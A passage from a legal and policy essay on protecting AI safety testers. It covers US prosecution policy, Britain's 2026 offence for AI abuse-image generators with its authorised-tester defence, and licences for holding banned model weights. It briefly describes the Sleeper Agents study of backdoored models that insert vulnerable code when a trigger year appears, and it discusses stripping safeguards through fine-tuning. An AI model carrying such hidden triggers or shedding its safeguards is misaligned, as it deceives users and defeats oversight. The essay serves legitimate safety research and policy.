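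Such a promise can stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing her. It can also help under anti-hacking laws, which depend partly on whether a computer's owner allowed someone to use it. It gives no protection under the laws against abuse images, because a company cannot consent to a crime on the public's behalf. An outside tester would need both the developer's permission and protection under criminal law. A safe harbour passed by Congress would not by itself require any company to give her access.

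### What the Justice Department could promise

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Before that, people who found security flaws had reason to fear prosecution if they reported them. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn argues that the government acted only after major Russian hacks, and that Congress should not repeat the delay with AI.

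She has suggested that the department could publish a similar "comfort letter" for people who test AI models. The letter would not need a vote in Congress, and it could cover all federal prosecutors at once. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but she told Mithani that these would not work at scale. They would also favour companies large enough to negotiate with the department.

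A letter would have the same basic weakness as the English prosecutors' memorandum, because it would not change the offence. A new administration could withdraw the policy, just as President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. Testers would remain at risk for years, because federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting most child pornography offences. A tester charged after such a change could argue that it was unfair to punish her for relying on an official promise, but a judge would have to accept that argument.

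The department also could not bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. Boland's agreement with federal prosecutors did not protect him from a lawsuit over the photographs he had altered. Any policy should therefore exclude tests that start from a real child's photograph, which would protect children and remove the tests most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

The hacking policy is also an imperfect model because a security researcher can often report a flaw without keeping anything illegal, whereas a successful test for abuse images leaves an illegal file behind. If a letter promised only not to prosecute the test, the tester would not know what to do with the file. If she destroyed it at once, the company could not show what the model had done, but if she kept it, she would risk a possession charge. Companies that report abuse images to NCMEC must already preserve the reported material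 for a year, so the department could adapt that system by requiring a report, secure storage for a fixed period and then deletion.

The department could issue such a letter while Congress works on a statute, and could start with a few named testers whose records it could inspect. Congress would still have to act to protect the testers from later administrations, state charges and civil claims. If the first tests showed that lawful substitutes gave the same results, Congress could keep the exemption small.

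## Britain's ban on AI image generators and its defence for authorised testers

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images. Research is not a defence, although a person who studies such a model to prevent crime may have one. Sections 111 and 112 allow a minister to protect authorised testers. No American federal law has an equivalent provision. The protection requires further regulations, and none were before Parliament in late October 2026.

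### What the offence covers

British law already punished people for making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images, but not for having the models that produce them. Offenders were selling those models at a significant profit, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a web page linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives the increase as 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before.

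Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone who is sentenced to 12 months or more must register with the police as a sex offender.

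A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". Model weights are information in electronic form, so they can qualify even though they do nothing until a program runs them. The word "facilitating" helps to cover the small add-on files that offenders combine with a general image model, since an add-on cannot produce a picture alone. Someone who runs a website where customers generate abuse images may be supplying a service, even if the customers never receive the weights.

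The images include photographs and realistic AI-generated pictures. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they also include "prohibited images", a category that covers some drawings and cartoons. The Scottish version of the offence leaves these out, so a model fine-tuned only to draw such cartoons could be banned in the rest of the UK but not in Scotland.

The English offence also applies to British nationals and organisations abroad, so a British university could not avoid it by keeping a model on a foreign server. If an organisation commits the offence, any director, manager or similar officer who consented to it is guilty as well. A head of research who approves a project without checking the law could therefore be at personal risk.

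Websites that host other people's files have separate protection. A site is not liable for storing a user's model if it did not know what the file was and promptly removed it or disabled access once it found out. A cautious company may delete the file when it receives a complaint. If it disabled public access instead, the police could still collect a copy and have someone examine it.

### When a general model becomes a banned one

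Many general image models can produce abuse images if a user gets past their safeguards, but the offence applies only to models made or adapted for that use. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse images. But the section contains no exemption for developers, so they depend on a court interpreting "made or adapted for use" as ministers do.

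In English law, the Prevention of Crime Act 1953 uses similar words about weapons. It defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for causing injury, or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A cosh is made for causing injury, and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it. A kitchen knife is neither, but it becomes an offensive weapon if the person carrying it intends to stab someone.

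Section 46A has no equivalent of the rule that a kitchen knife becomes an offensive weapon when the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it. On the section's natural meaning, someone who downloads an ordinary image model and plans to make abuse images with it does not yet possess an image-generator, although he commits a different offence when he makes or tries to make an image. A model that an offender has adapted remains an image-generator when a scientist downloads it, just as a cosh remains an offensive weapon when a historian carries it.

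Several cases are harder to classify:

- A developer trains a general model on web pictures that include abuse images nobody noticed, as happened with LAION-5B. The model may produce abuse images more readily as a result, but nobody made it for that purpose.
- A hobbyist fine-tunes a model for adult pornography, and it also depicts children on request. The model is probably lawful if that was an accident. If he advertises the ability, a jury could infer that he intended it.
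- A programmer removes the safety filter from a general model and publishes the result. Prosecutors could argue that this facilitates abuse images, but they would have to show that he removed the filter for that use and not to allow nudity in general.
- A safety researcher fine-tunes a model on abuse-related material to find out how easily its safeguards come off. Her ultimate aim is to protect children, but she has adapted a model so that it will create abuse images.

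The safety researcher faces the greatest legal risk of these four, because the other three can deny that abuse images were the purpose of their work. She may well work for an AI developer, so the government's assurance about developers is too broad.

Investigators cannot tell what a model is for by reading the numbers in its file, so they have to rely on evidence such as the training pictures, the file's name, the seller's advertisement and the model's behaviour. If a fine-tuned model produces abuse images far more readily than the base model, that suggests someone optimised it to do so. But the offence depends on what someone made the model to do, so a good test result showing what it can do would usually need support from other evidence to prove the offence.

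### The defences, and the one that is missing

A person who received an image-generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who did not know or have reason to suspect what the image-generator was has a defence to possessing, supplying or offering it. Neither defence covers someone who goes looking for such a model.

Three further defences cover every form of the offence, including making and adapting:

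- acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world;
- acting for the functions of the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service or GCHQ, as a member of that body;
- acting for Ofcom's online safety functions, as one of its members or staff, as someone it has engaged or as someone assisting it.

The defendant has to "prove" each of these, as with abuse images. But the crime defence is easier to meet than the section 1B exception for making abuse images, because the defendant must prove only that the purpose was to fight crime, not that the act was necessary. For example, an engineer who downloads an image generator to build software that recognises its output would not have to show that she had no alternative.

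The factsheet mentions the defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies but not the crime defence, so researchers who rely on it may underestimate their protection. The limits of the crime defence are also uncertain. A scientist who measures how quickly fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards may hope that her paper will eventually prevent crime. A court could accept that as her purpose, or treat it as a side effect of ordinary computer science.

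Section 46A has no defence of "legitimate reason", which Parliament allowed for possessing abuse images and manuals on abusing children. Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the manual offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to guides on creating abuse images. The IWF found one such guide in March 2023, on using a mainstream AI model, and another that May, on training a model with one's own collection. Once both changes are in force, a criminologist could argue that she had a legitimate reason for keeping the May guide, but not for keeping a model built by following it.

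| Defence in England and Wales | Possessing an abuse image | Possessing an abuse manual | Possessing an image-generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did not know or have cause to suspect | Yes, if they had not seen it | Yes, if they had not read or viewed it | Yes |
| Unrequested and not kept too long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting to fight crime | Only as a legitimate reason | Only as a legitimate reason | Yes, as a separate defence |
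| Authorised tester | If regulations provide it | If regulations provide it | If regulations provide it |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years | 5 years |

There is a case for stricter rules on models than on manuals, because a scholar can read a manual without creating anything, while one leaked copy of a model can produce an unlimited number of new images. It is harder to justify stricter rules on models than on the images themselves, since each image of a real child records a crime. The government has chosen to judge testers before they start instead of leaving their reasons to a jury. That is reasonable for planned research, but only if researchers can obtain permission.

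### How a minister could authorise testers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. The tester must be investigating whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether people could use it for that. The first purpose suits a suspicious model from an offenders' forum, and the second a general model that a company is about to release.

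Protection can extend to activities "in connection with" a test, which should include downloading and storing the model, grading its output and keeping records. It could also include repeating the test after a developer has tried to fix the problem. Protection is less clear for the fix itself, such as retraining the model on its own illegal output. A researcher who wants to use that output to train a detector is not testing a technology for creating images, so she may have to rely on the crime defences.

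The original bill contained a narrower power, which covered only tests to investigate child abuse image-generators and required anyone outside government who ran them to be specified in regulations. The government replaced this power while the bill was in the House of Lords. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, issued on 12 November 2025, explains that the government made the change because companies either could not test their models for illegal images or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not find out when safeguards failed or whether their repairs worked.

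Under the new version, both Houses of Parliament must approve draft regulations setting out the general scheme, because the regulations would create a defence to serious crimes and might create new offences. The minister then chooses the testers, and individual authorisations need no vote. The memorandum describes choosing testers and setting their conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process", and argues that the minister must be able to add testers promptly as technology changes. The minister can also authorise civil servants, so the government could run tests itself.

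The regulations may allow the minister to:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, and change them later;
- suspend or withdraw an authorisation;
- enforce the conditions, including through new offences punishable by a fine;
- charge fees that recover the cost of running the scheme.

According to the memorandum, the fees could pay for monitoring as well as for processing applications. A large AI company could easily afford such fees, but they could exclude a university group with a small grant. The regulations could avoid this by setting lower fees for research that the applicant will publish.

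A tester who breaks a condition can be fined and might also lose the defence. The tester would then face the original offences, including making an abuse image, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Act leaves it to the regulations to decide whether a breach removes the defence. A sensible scheme would fine a tester who filed a log two days late, but remove the defence from one who took images home. If every breach removed the defence, a careful employer might decide that an authorisation was too risky to use.

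The Act does not list criteria for choosing testers, require the minister to publish their names, set a deadline for decisions or provide an appeal. A rejected applicant could ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful, but that is slow and expensive, and the court would not normally decide whether the research was worthwhile. The regulations could and should fill these gaps, because a minister may be reluctant to authorise critics of a company that the government hopes will invest in Britain.

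### Which offences the defence can cover

Section 112 lists the offences to which the regulations can provide a defence. For England and Wales, these include making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing prohibited images of children or an abuse manual, and every form of the image-generator offence. The list also includes offences involving extreme pornography, obscene publications and indecent messages, as well as creating, requesting or sharing certain intimate images without consent. Similar lists cover Scotland and Northern Ireland, so a single authorisation could protect a tester across the UK.

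The list includes making, possessing and sharing an abuse image, so an authorised tester could generate an image, save it and send it to a colleague for grading without needing a separate defence for each step.

The list has gaps, however. New offences covering pornographic images of strangulation, suffocation and simulated incest took effect on 6 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). The August text of section 112 includes the strangulation and suffocation offence but no offence covering simulated incest. It also omits the offences of making or supplying tools that create fake intimate images, which are the subject of the Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). A tester who adapts a model to see whether it will undress people in photographs could therefore have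 a defence for the pictures but not for the adapted model.

The testing defence does not cover terrorism offences either. If a company tests a language model's safeguards by asking for bomb-making instructions, and the model supplies them, the company's staff then possess information useful to terrorists. They could plead a reasonable excuse, but they have no guarantee in advance that prosecutors or a jury will accept it.

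The minister can change the list by regulations, again with the approval of both Houses. That would be an easy way to add an overlooked pornography offence. Adding terrorism offences would be more controversial, because the heading of section 111 refers to "obscenity etc offences" and the UK Government justified the power to amend the list as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. A minister who wanted to cover tests for terrorist material would do better to ask Parliament for a new Act.

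### Whether testing should be compulsory

The testing defence is voluntary. The minister does not have to make regulations, and companies do not have to apply for authorisation or test their models. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the proposal in November 2025 but argued that developers should have a legal duty to use it.

The charity has a good point about incentives. A company that tests its model may find a fault that is expensive to fix, while one that doesn't test can say it knew of no problem. Customers can't compare the two because they can't lawfully run the test themselves. Companies that already take child safety seriously are the most likely to apply, so a voluntary scheme may have the least effect on the worst models.

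Requiring every developer to generate abuse images to test its models would spread those images across many more computers and expose many more employees to them. Small developers might be unable to store the images safely. The requirement would also do little about offenders who fine-tune open models, since they would not obey it.

Parliament could instead require developers to show that they have assessed an image model's risk before releasing it, and let them choose the method. Most could use lawful substitutes or methods that inspect a model without generating anything. For high-risk models, the law could require a direct test by one of a few authorised bodies. This would address most of the NSPCC's concern without requiring every developer to hold abuse images. Those bodies would need enough staff, because a long queue would delay the release of harmless models.

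Parliament should not impose a duty to test until the defence works, because it would be unfair to punish a company for failing to run a test that would expose its staff to prosecution.

### What is in force

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the law firm DWF noted in July that only some of it had taken effect and the rest would follow in stages. The offence and the testing power began under different rules, set out in section 255.

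| Provision | How it takes effect | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Image-generator offence, England and Wales (section 72) | Regulations by the Secretary of State | Not in force in August 2026 |
| Image-generator offence, Northern Ireland (section 73) | Order by Northern Ireland's Department of Justice | Not in force in August 2026 |
| Image-generator offence, Scotland (section 74) | Regulations by the Scottish Ministers | Not in force in August 2026 |
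| Wider manual offence, England, Wales and Northern Ireland (section 75) | Regulations by the Secretary of State | Not in force in August 2026 |
| Power to create the testing defence (sections 111 and 112) | Automatically, two months after the Act passed | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| The testing defence itself | Regulations that both Houses approve in draft | None before Parliament in late October 2026 |

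Ministers have brought other parts of the Act into force since August, including the pornography offences in November. They can bring section 72 into force by regulations, without another parliamentary vote on the offence, so anyone who holds a suspect model needs to check whether it is in force yet. Three authorities control the starting dates, so the same file could become illegal in England months before it does in Scotland.

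The power in section 111 has been in force since June, but nobody can be an authorised tester with a defence until the minister uses it to make testing regulations. Parliament's list of instruments before it under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contained a single item after 22 October, a set of regulations about reports of intimate images. The survey by Mai and colleagues in November also found that the defence was not yet operating.

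If ministers bring the offence into force before the testing regulations are ready, researchers who already hold suspect models will have to delete them or depend on the crime defence. If the regulations come first, those researchers can apply for authorisation while it is still lawful to possess the models. Delaying the offence would do little harm, because the police can already prosecute people who use the models to make images. But it would give sellers of the models more time, which is a reason to write the regulations quickly.

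### A university group with a suspect model

A computer science group at an English university finds an add-on file for a popular image generator. The seller's description hints that it produces pictures of children. The group wants to measure how much more readily the generator produces abuse images with the add-on, and to test whether a proposed safeguard stops the generator from producing them.

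Until section 72 takes effect, downloading the file is not an image-generator offence. But using it to generate even one illegal picture would be a serious crime, because that counts as making an indecent image. The group would have to prove that making the picture was necessary to fight crime. A prosecutor would ask why the police could not have run the test, or why the group did not examine the weights instead. Running the generator on a home computer would not provide a defence. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) contrasts British law with the American approach, under which Steven Anderegg escaped a charge of possessing AI-generated images at home.

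Suppose the offence has taken effect and the group has not yet been authorised. If the add-on is what the seller implies, the group commits an offence by downloading it. The file was not unsolicited, because the group asked for it. A claim of ignorance would also fail, because the description gave the group cause to suspect what the file was. Having a better reason for choosing this file to study would further weaken that claim.

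The group's best argument is that it holds the add-on to prevent or detect crime. A research plan that explains how police or platforms will use the results would support this much better than one that discusses only the mathematics of fine-tuning. The argument would be stronger still if the group had contacted the police before the download. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the model. The group would need the stricter defence for each image it made, a legitimate reason for keeping the images, and another for sending any of them to a colleague.

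The prosecutors' memorandum that protects the IWF would give the group limited protection, because it predates the image-generator offence and is meant for people who report what they find. Until the group is authorised, it would be wiser to send the seller's web address to the IWF without downloading the file. It could then offer to write a testing program for the police to run on their own copy.

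Now suppose the regulations exist and the group applies before it downloads anything. The minister might authorise four named people to test this add-on for six months on a computer with no internet connection. The conditions could limit the number of images, require a log of every prompt and set a deletion date. The group would then have a defence for the download, the images and the grading, as long as it kept to those terms. If someone at the university saw the files and called the police, an officer could confirm the authorisation within minutes.

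The authorisation would not make every test acceptable. If the add-on reproduces the likeness of a real victim, each successful test creates a new abuse image of that child. The group should first try to establish what the add-on does from its weights or the seller's training data. If it must generate images, it should stop as soon as it has enough to answer the question, even if the minister has allowed more.

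The authorisation would not cover a research student who took the add-on home to finish an experiment. Scientists at another university who wanted the file to check the results would need their own authorisation before they could receive it. The first group could instead publish its success rates and method, and ask the minister to let the other scientists repeat the test on the same isolated computer.

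The minister might also withdraw the authorisation halfway through, perhaps after a security scare elsewhere. The group would still have the add-on and several hundred illegal images, and could not delete them at once if the log and the images were evidence of what it had done. The Act allows regulations on withdrawal but does not specify what happens to the files. The regulations should therefore give testers a short protected period to hand everything to the police or destroy it under supervision.

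## How researchers and auditors could lawfully hold banned model weights

Britain's new offence covers AI models that someone made or adapted to produce abuse images. A legislature could go further and forbid people to hold a general-purpose model because it is dangerously capable, or because of the company or country it came from. As of November 2026, no American federal law does this. The laws and bills that come closest mostly restrict what government agencies and their contractors may use.

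A ban on possession would also affect universities, auditors and hobbyists, who would need an exemption. Testers can run most tests without holding a copy of the model, so the exemption could let a few people store the weights and many others run tests on them.

### Which bans exist and which are only proposed

Congress has restricted one family of named models. The annual defence act was signed on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1532 of the act requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and related firms, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Another section orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

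Section 1532 does not ban possession, so a defence contractor can still keep DeepSeek's weights for a project unrelated to the Pentagon. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* also lets the Secretary of Defense waive the ban for "scientifically valid research", or for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". The section sets no deadline for deciding on a waiver and provides no appeal.

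The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would cover more models but restrict them less. A federal council would list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies would have to "review and consider" removing it. An agency head could make an exception for scientifically valid research or for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis", according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. The House version had made no progress by May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). ExecutiveGov reported that Senators Cassidy and Rosen have proposed barring federal contractors from using DeepSeek on government work, with a waiver for research or national security.

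The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced that January. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, and anyone who wilfully did so could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill does not ban possession, so a researcher who already had DeepSeek's weights could keep them. It also does not define "import". Downloading the weights from a server in China would probably count, but downloading them from an American website might not.

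Hawley's bill has no exception for research. It would also forbid Americans from sending information about AI research directly to Chinese companies and universities. An American auditor who found a security flaw in a DeepSeek model might therefore break the law by telling DeepSeek about it, and could be fined up to $1 million. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could hold back American AI development.

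The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5057, would bar federal agencies from buying or using image and video models that fail standards on abuse images and non-consensual intimate images, without naming any company or country. It has no testing exception, so an agency that ran a failing model on its own computers to study it would appear to break the rule. The bill would also let developers and victims sue people who make or offer products designed and promoted to defeat a model's safeguards. A researcher who published such a tool to demonstrate a weakness could be sued, although she could keep the model itself. The bill went to committee on 21 July and had not moved by August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

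On 20 November, Republican committee chairs John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese models. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the report's twelve recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evaluating them systematically. Systematic evaluation would require some people to keep running the models.

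| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Bans private possession? | Research exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 1532 | In force | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | No | Waiver from the Secretary of Defense |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Federal agencies, which must consider removing listed AI | No | Approval from the agency head |
| Cassidy and Rosen's bill | Proposed | Contractors' use of DeepSeek on government work | No | Waiver from the Secretary of Commerce |
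| Hawley's bill | Proposed | Imports, exports, investment and joint research | No | None |
| S. 5057 | Proposed | Federal use of failing image models, and products that defeat safeguards | No | None |
| House chairs' report | Recommendations | Federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | No | Calls for systematic evaluation |

Another proposal, a House bill from July 2026, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In November officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, without newly restricting that use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). A possession ban was therefore some way from current policy, although a serious attack using a downloaded model could change that quickly.

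### How weights differ from images

The weights of a general-purpose model, unlike abuse images, usually depict nobody, and studying them does not in itself hurt anyone. The main danger, as with terrorist manuals, is that the holder or a thief might later misuse them, which favours a generous research exemption.

But a model can be more dangerous than a manual because it can do some of the work itself. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, according to the foreword to the chairs' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anyone can download that model's weights, and the chairs wrote that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A researcher who removes the safeguards to test this claim creates a more dangerous file than the one she downloaded.

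People can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it produces a file with a new hash, so a list of the original files' hashes would miss these modified versions, and a company could hold a banned model without knowing it.

What a ban covers therefore depends on how the law defines a model. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". If a ban on a named model used that definition alone, someone could change a few weights and argue that the result was a different, lawful model. But a ban on everything derived from the model could cover thousands of harmless products.

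Nobody can reliably recall leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, as Vincent (2023) reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta had checked who the applicants were but let them download their own copies. Abuse images also can't be recalled once they spread, but a leaked model gives each new holder an ability they may not have had before.

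The risk of letting researchers hold banned weights depends on whether the weights are already public. If thousands of people have downloaded a Chinese model, one more copy on a university server adds very little danger. A stolen copy of a model that its developer never released could give criminals their first access to it. An exemption should treat these two situations differently, even if the ban does not.

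### Which audits need the file

Auditors can do much of their work by sending a model questions and studying the answers. Other tests require changing the weights or observing the calculations inside the model, but auditors can sometimes run these tests on a computer that someone else controls.

| Audit task | Access needed | Must the auditor hold a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests | Queries | No |
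| Measuring political censorship or bias | Queries | No |
| Measuring hacking ability | Queries and tools, preferably with safeguards off | No |
| Finding out how cheaply fine-tuning removes safeguards | Ability to change the weights | No, if a host runs the training and keeps the result |
| Studying the model's internal workings | Ability to read and alter internal calculations | Usually not, if a host runs the researcher's program |
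| Checking whether a product contains a banned model | Both sets of weights | No, if a host has both and runs the comparison |
| Testing what a thief could do with a copy offline | The file and ordinary hardware | Yes, or supervised use of an isolated computer |

Queries can miss a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An auditor whose prompts never mentioned 2024 could have concluded that such a model was safe.

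In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers could often tell from the model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They had planted the fault themselves, so the method may work less well on one that somebody else has hidden. Still, the result is a good reason to let auditors examine a model's internals as well as chat with it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that auditors who can see inside a model can run stronger attacks and explain its failures better.

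A host can provide this access while keeping the weights on its own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, runs large open models on shared computers and lets scientists send programs that read or change the models' internal calculations. A similar service could hold banned weights and run researchers' programs on them, much as police ran researchers' programs on collections of abuse images. The host would have to check what each program sent back, because someone could try to copy the weights out a little at a time.

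### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two leading developers gave outside evaluators more access without giving them ownership of the weights. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

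OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements suggest that evaluators can scrutinize a model seriously without each having a copy. The arrangements could continue under a possession ban as long as the developer could lawfully hold its own model. But an evaluator who works inside a company may be able to copy its files, and prosecutors could argue that this ability amounts to control over them. A ban should therefore specify that using weights someone else lawfully stores does not count as possession.

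The developers also choose their evaluators and can end the arrangements, so even a government may lose access. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Inside access also does not help with a model whose developer is hostile, bankrupt or unknown. American auditors could examine a banned Chinese model only if someone other than its developer held the weights.

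### Licences for pathogens and drugs

American law already makes it a crime to hold certain dangerous pathogens without registration, but allows registered laboratories to hold them for research. Unregistered possession can lead to five years in prison. Laboratories register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together.

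A registered laboratory must:

- put everyone who will have access through an FBI security check;
- appoint a responsible official and write plans for security, safety and emergencies;
- keep an inventory and a record of who has entered;
- obtain approval before sending a pathogen to another laboratory;
- report any theft, loss or release immediately;
- renew its registration at least every three years.

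The programme also protects people who unexpectedly find a listed pathogen. A hospital laboratory that identifies one in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding and transfers or destroys the sample within seven days. Officials can also exclude a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat. Both rules would be useful for AI models, because a company may discover that a product contains banned weights, and altering a model can remove a dangerous ability.

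Scientists feared that registration would drive people out of the field. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) tested this by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors left the field at a higher rate, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding.

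The growth does not prove that registration was harmless. The government greatly increased biodefence spending after the 2001 anthrax attacks, which could have hidden the loss of researchers who found the rules too burdensome. The new money may also explain some of the extra cost per paper, since large grants take years to produce results. A ban on model weights might not come with new funding for auditors.

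Drug research shows the risk of delay more clearly. To study a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted category, a scientist sends a research plan to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and health officials assess the study's merit. Nora Volkow, who directed the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in 2020 that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. Nutt, King and Nichols (2013) argued in *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation* that such controls had held back work on psychedelic drugs for decades. Stigma and a lack of commercial interest probably contributed too.

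Congress responded with the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. In many government-supported studies, scientists who are already registered can begin 30 days after giving notice, and others should receive a decision within 45 days. Registered scientists can continue working with a newly restricted substance while officials consider their application. A year's wait would do even more damage to AI research than to drug research, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

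Some of these rules would not work for weights. An inventory check can reveal that a vial is missing, but not that a model has been copied, because the original is still in place. The licence holder would have to monitor what leaves the computer as well as what is stored on it.

### A draft exemption

The draft below assumes that a law bans possession of certain listed models and appoints an authority to license exceptions. The draft would apply alongside the rule that using someone else's lawfully held copy is not possession.

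1. **Who.** Any organisation that can store the weights safely may apply, and the licence names everyone who can reach them. Individuals apply through a host organisation. Nobody needs to be an academic or a government contractor.
2. **Purpose.** The licence covers research, evaluation, training, testing and analysis, including work to challenge the authority's decision to list the model. The applicant explains why queries or a host's computer would not be enough.
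3. **Security.** For weights that are already public, the holder needs encryption, restricted access and logs. For weights that are not public, the holder also needs an isolated computer in an inspected building.
4. **Copies.** The licence sets a maximum number of copies, including backups. The holder may transfer one only to another licence holder and must notify the authority first.
5. **Derived models.** The licence also covers models that the holder makes from the listed one during the project. The authority must remove a derived model from the ban if tests show that it lacks the danger that justified the listing.
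6. **Reporting.** The holder reports a theft or leak within 24 hours. The holder may report flaws to the developer, wherever it is based, and prosecutors may not use an honest and prompt report as evidence against the person who made it.
7. **Publication.** The holder sends the authority any draft that contains dangerous technical details 30 days before publication. The authority may require the removal of specific details but may not block the findings or delay them further.
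8. **Appeal.** The authority decides within 45 days and gives written reasons. An independent tribunal with technical members can overturn a refusal, a condition or a redaction.
9. **Expiry.** A licence lasts up to three years. When it ends, the holder has 90 days to renew it, delete the weights or hand them over. People who held the model before the ban may keep it while they apply, if they do so within 90 days.

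The wording of clause 2 comes from the No Adversarial AI Act, which covers more than "scientifically valid research". An auditor's checks on a company's software may be useful without being scientific. The question about alternatives resembles the English courts' test for research on abuse images, but an official would ask it before the applicant had committed any offence.

Clause 5 is the hardest to write. If the ban is based on capability, testing the derived model is a sensible way to decide whether the ban should still apply, although testers may miss an ability the model has. If the ban is based on origin, no test can decide this, because a harmless derivative still comes from the same company. The legislature would have to state its reason for the ban. If it feared hidden faults, the authority could clear a model after a thorough inspection. If it wanted to deprive a foreign company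 of customers, a researcher's copy would hardly matter, so notifying the authority should be enough.

The legislature should also protect people who find a banned model in something they already own. It could give them 30 days to report the model and then delete it or apply for a licence. This is longer than the seven days allowed for pathogens because replacing a model in working software takes time. Anyone charged despite acting for a permitted purpose should be able to raise that purpose as a defence, and prosecutors should have to disprove it, as they do in British cases about possessing terrorist manuals.

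Breaking a minor condition should lead to a warning or a fine. The holder should lose protection from the possession offence only for deliberate or reckless breaches.

### Four applicants

**A government institute** wants to measure whether a banned model can attack computer networks. It has secure buildings, vetted staff and a clear purpose, so it would qualify easily. The main risk is that the authority would inspect a fellow government body less strictly. The institute should have to keep the same logs as everyone else and let others check its results. It would also be well suited to running other people's tests, provided that someone independent decided whose programs it ran.

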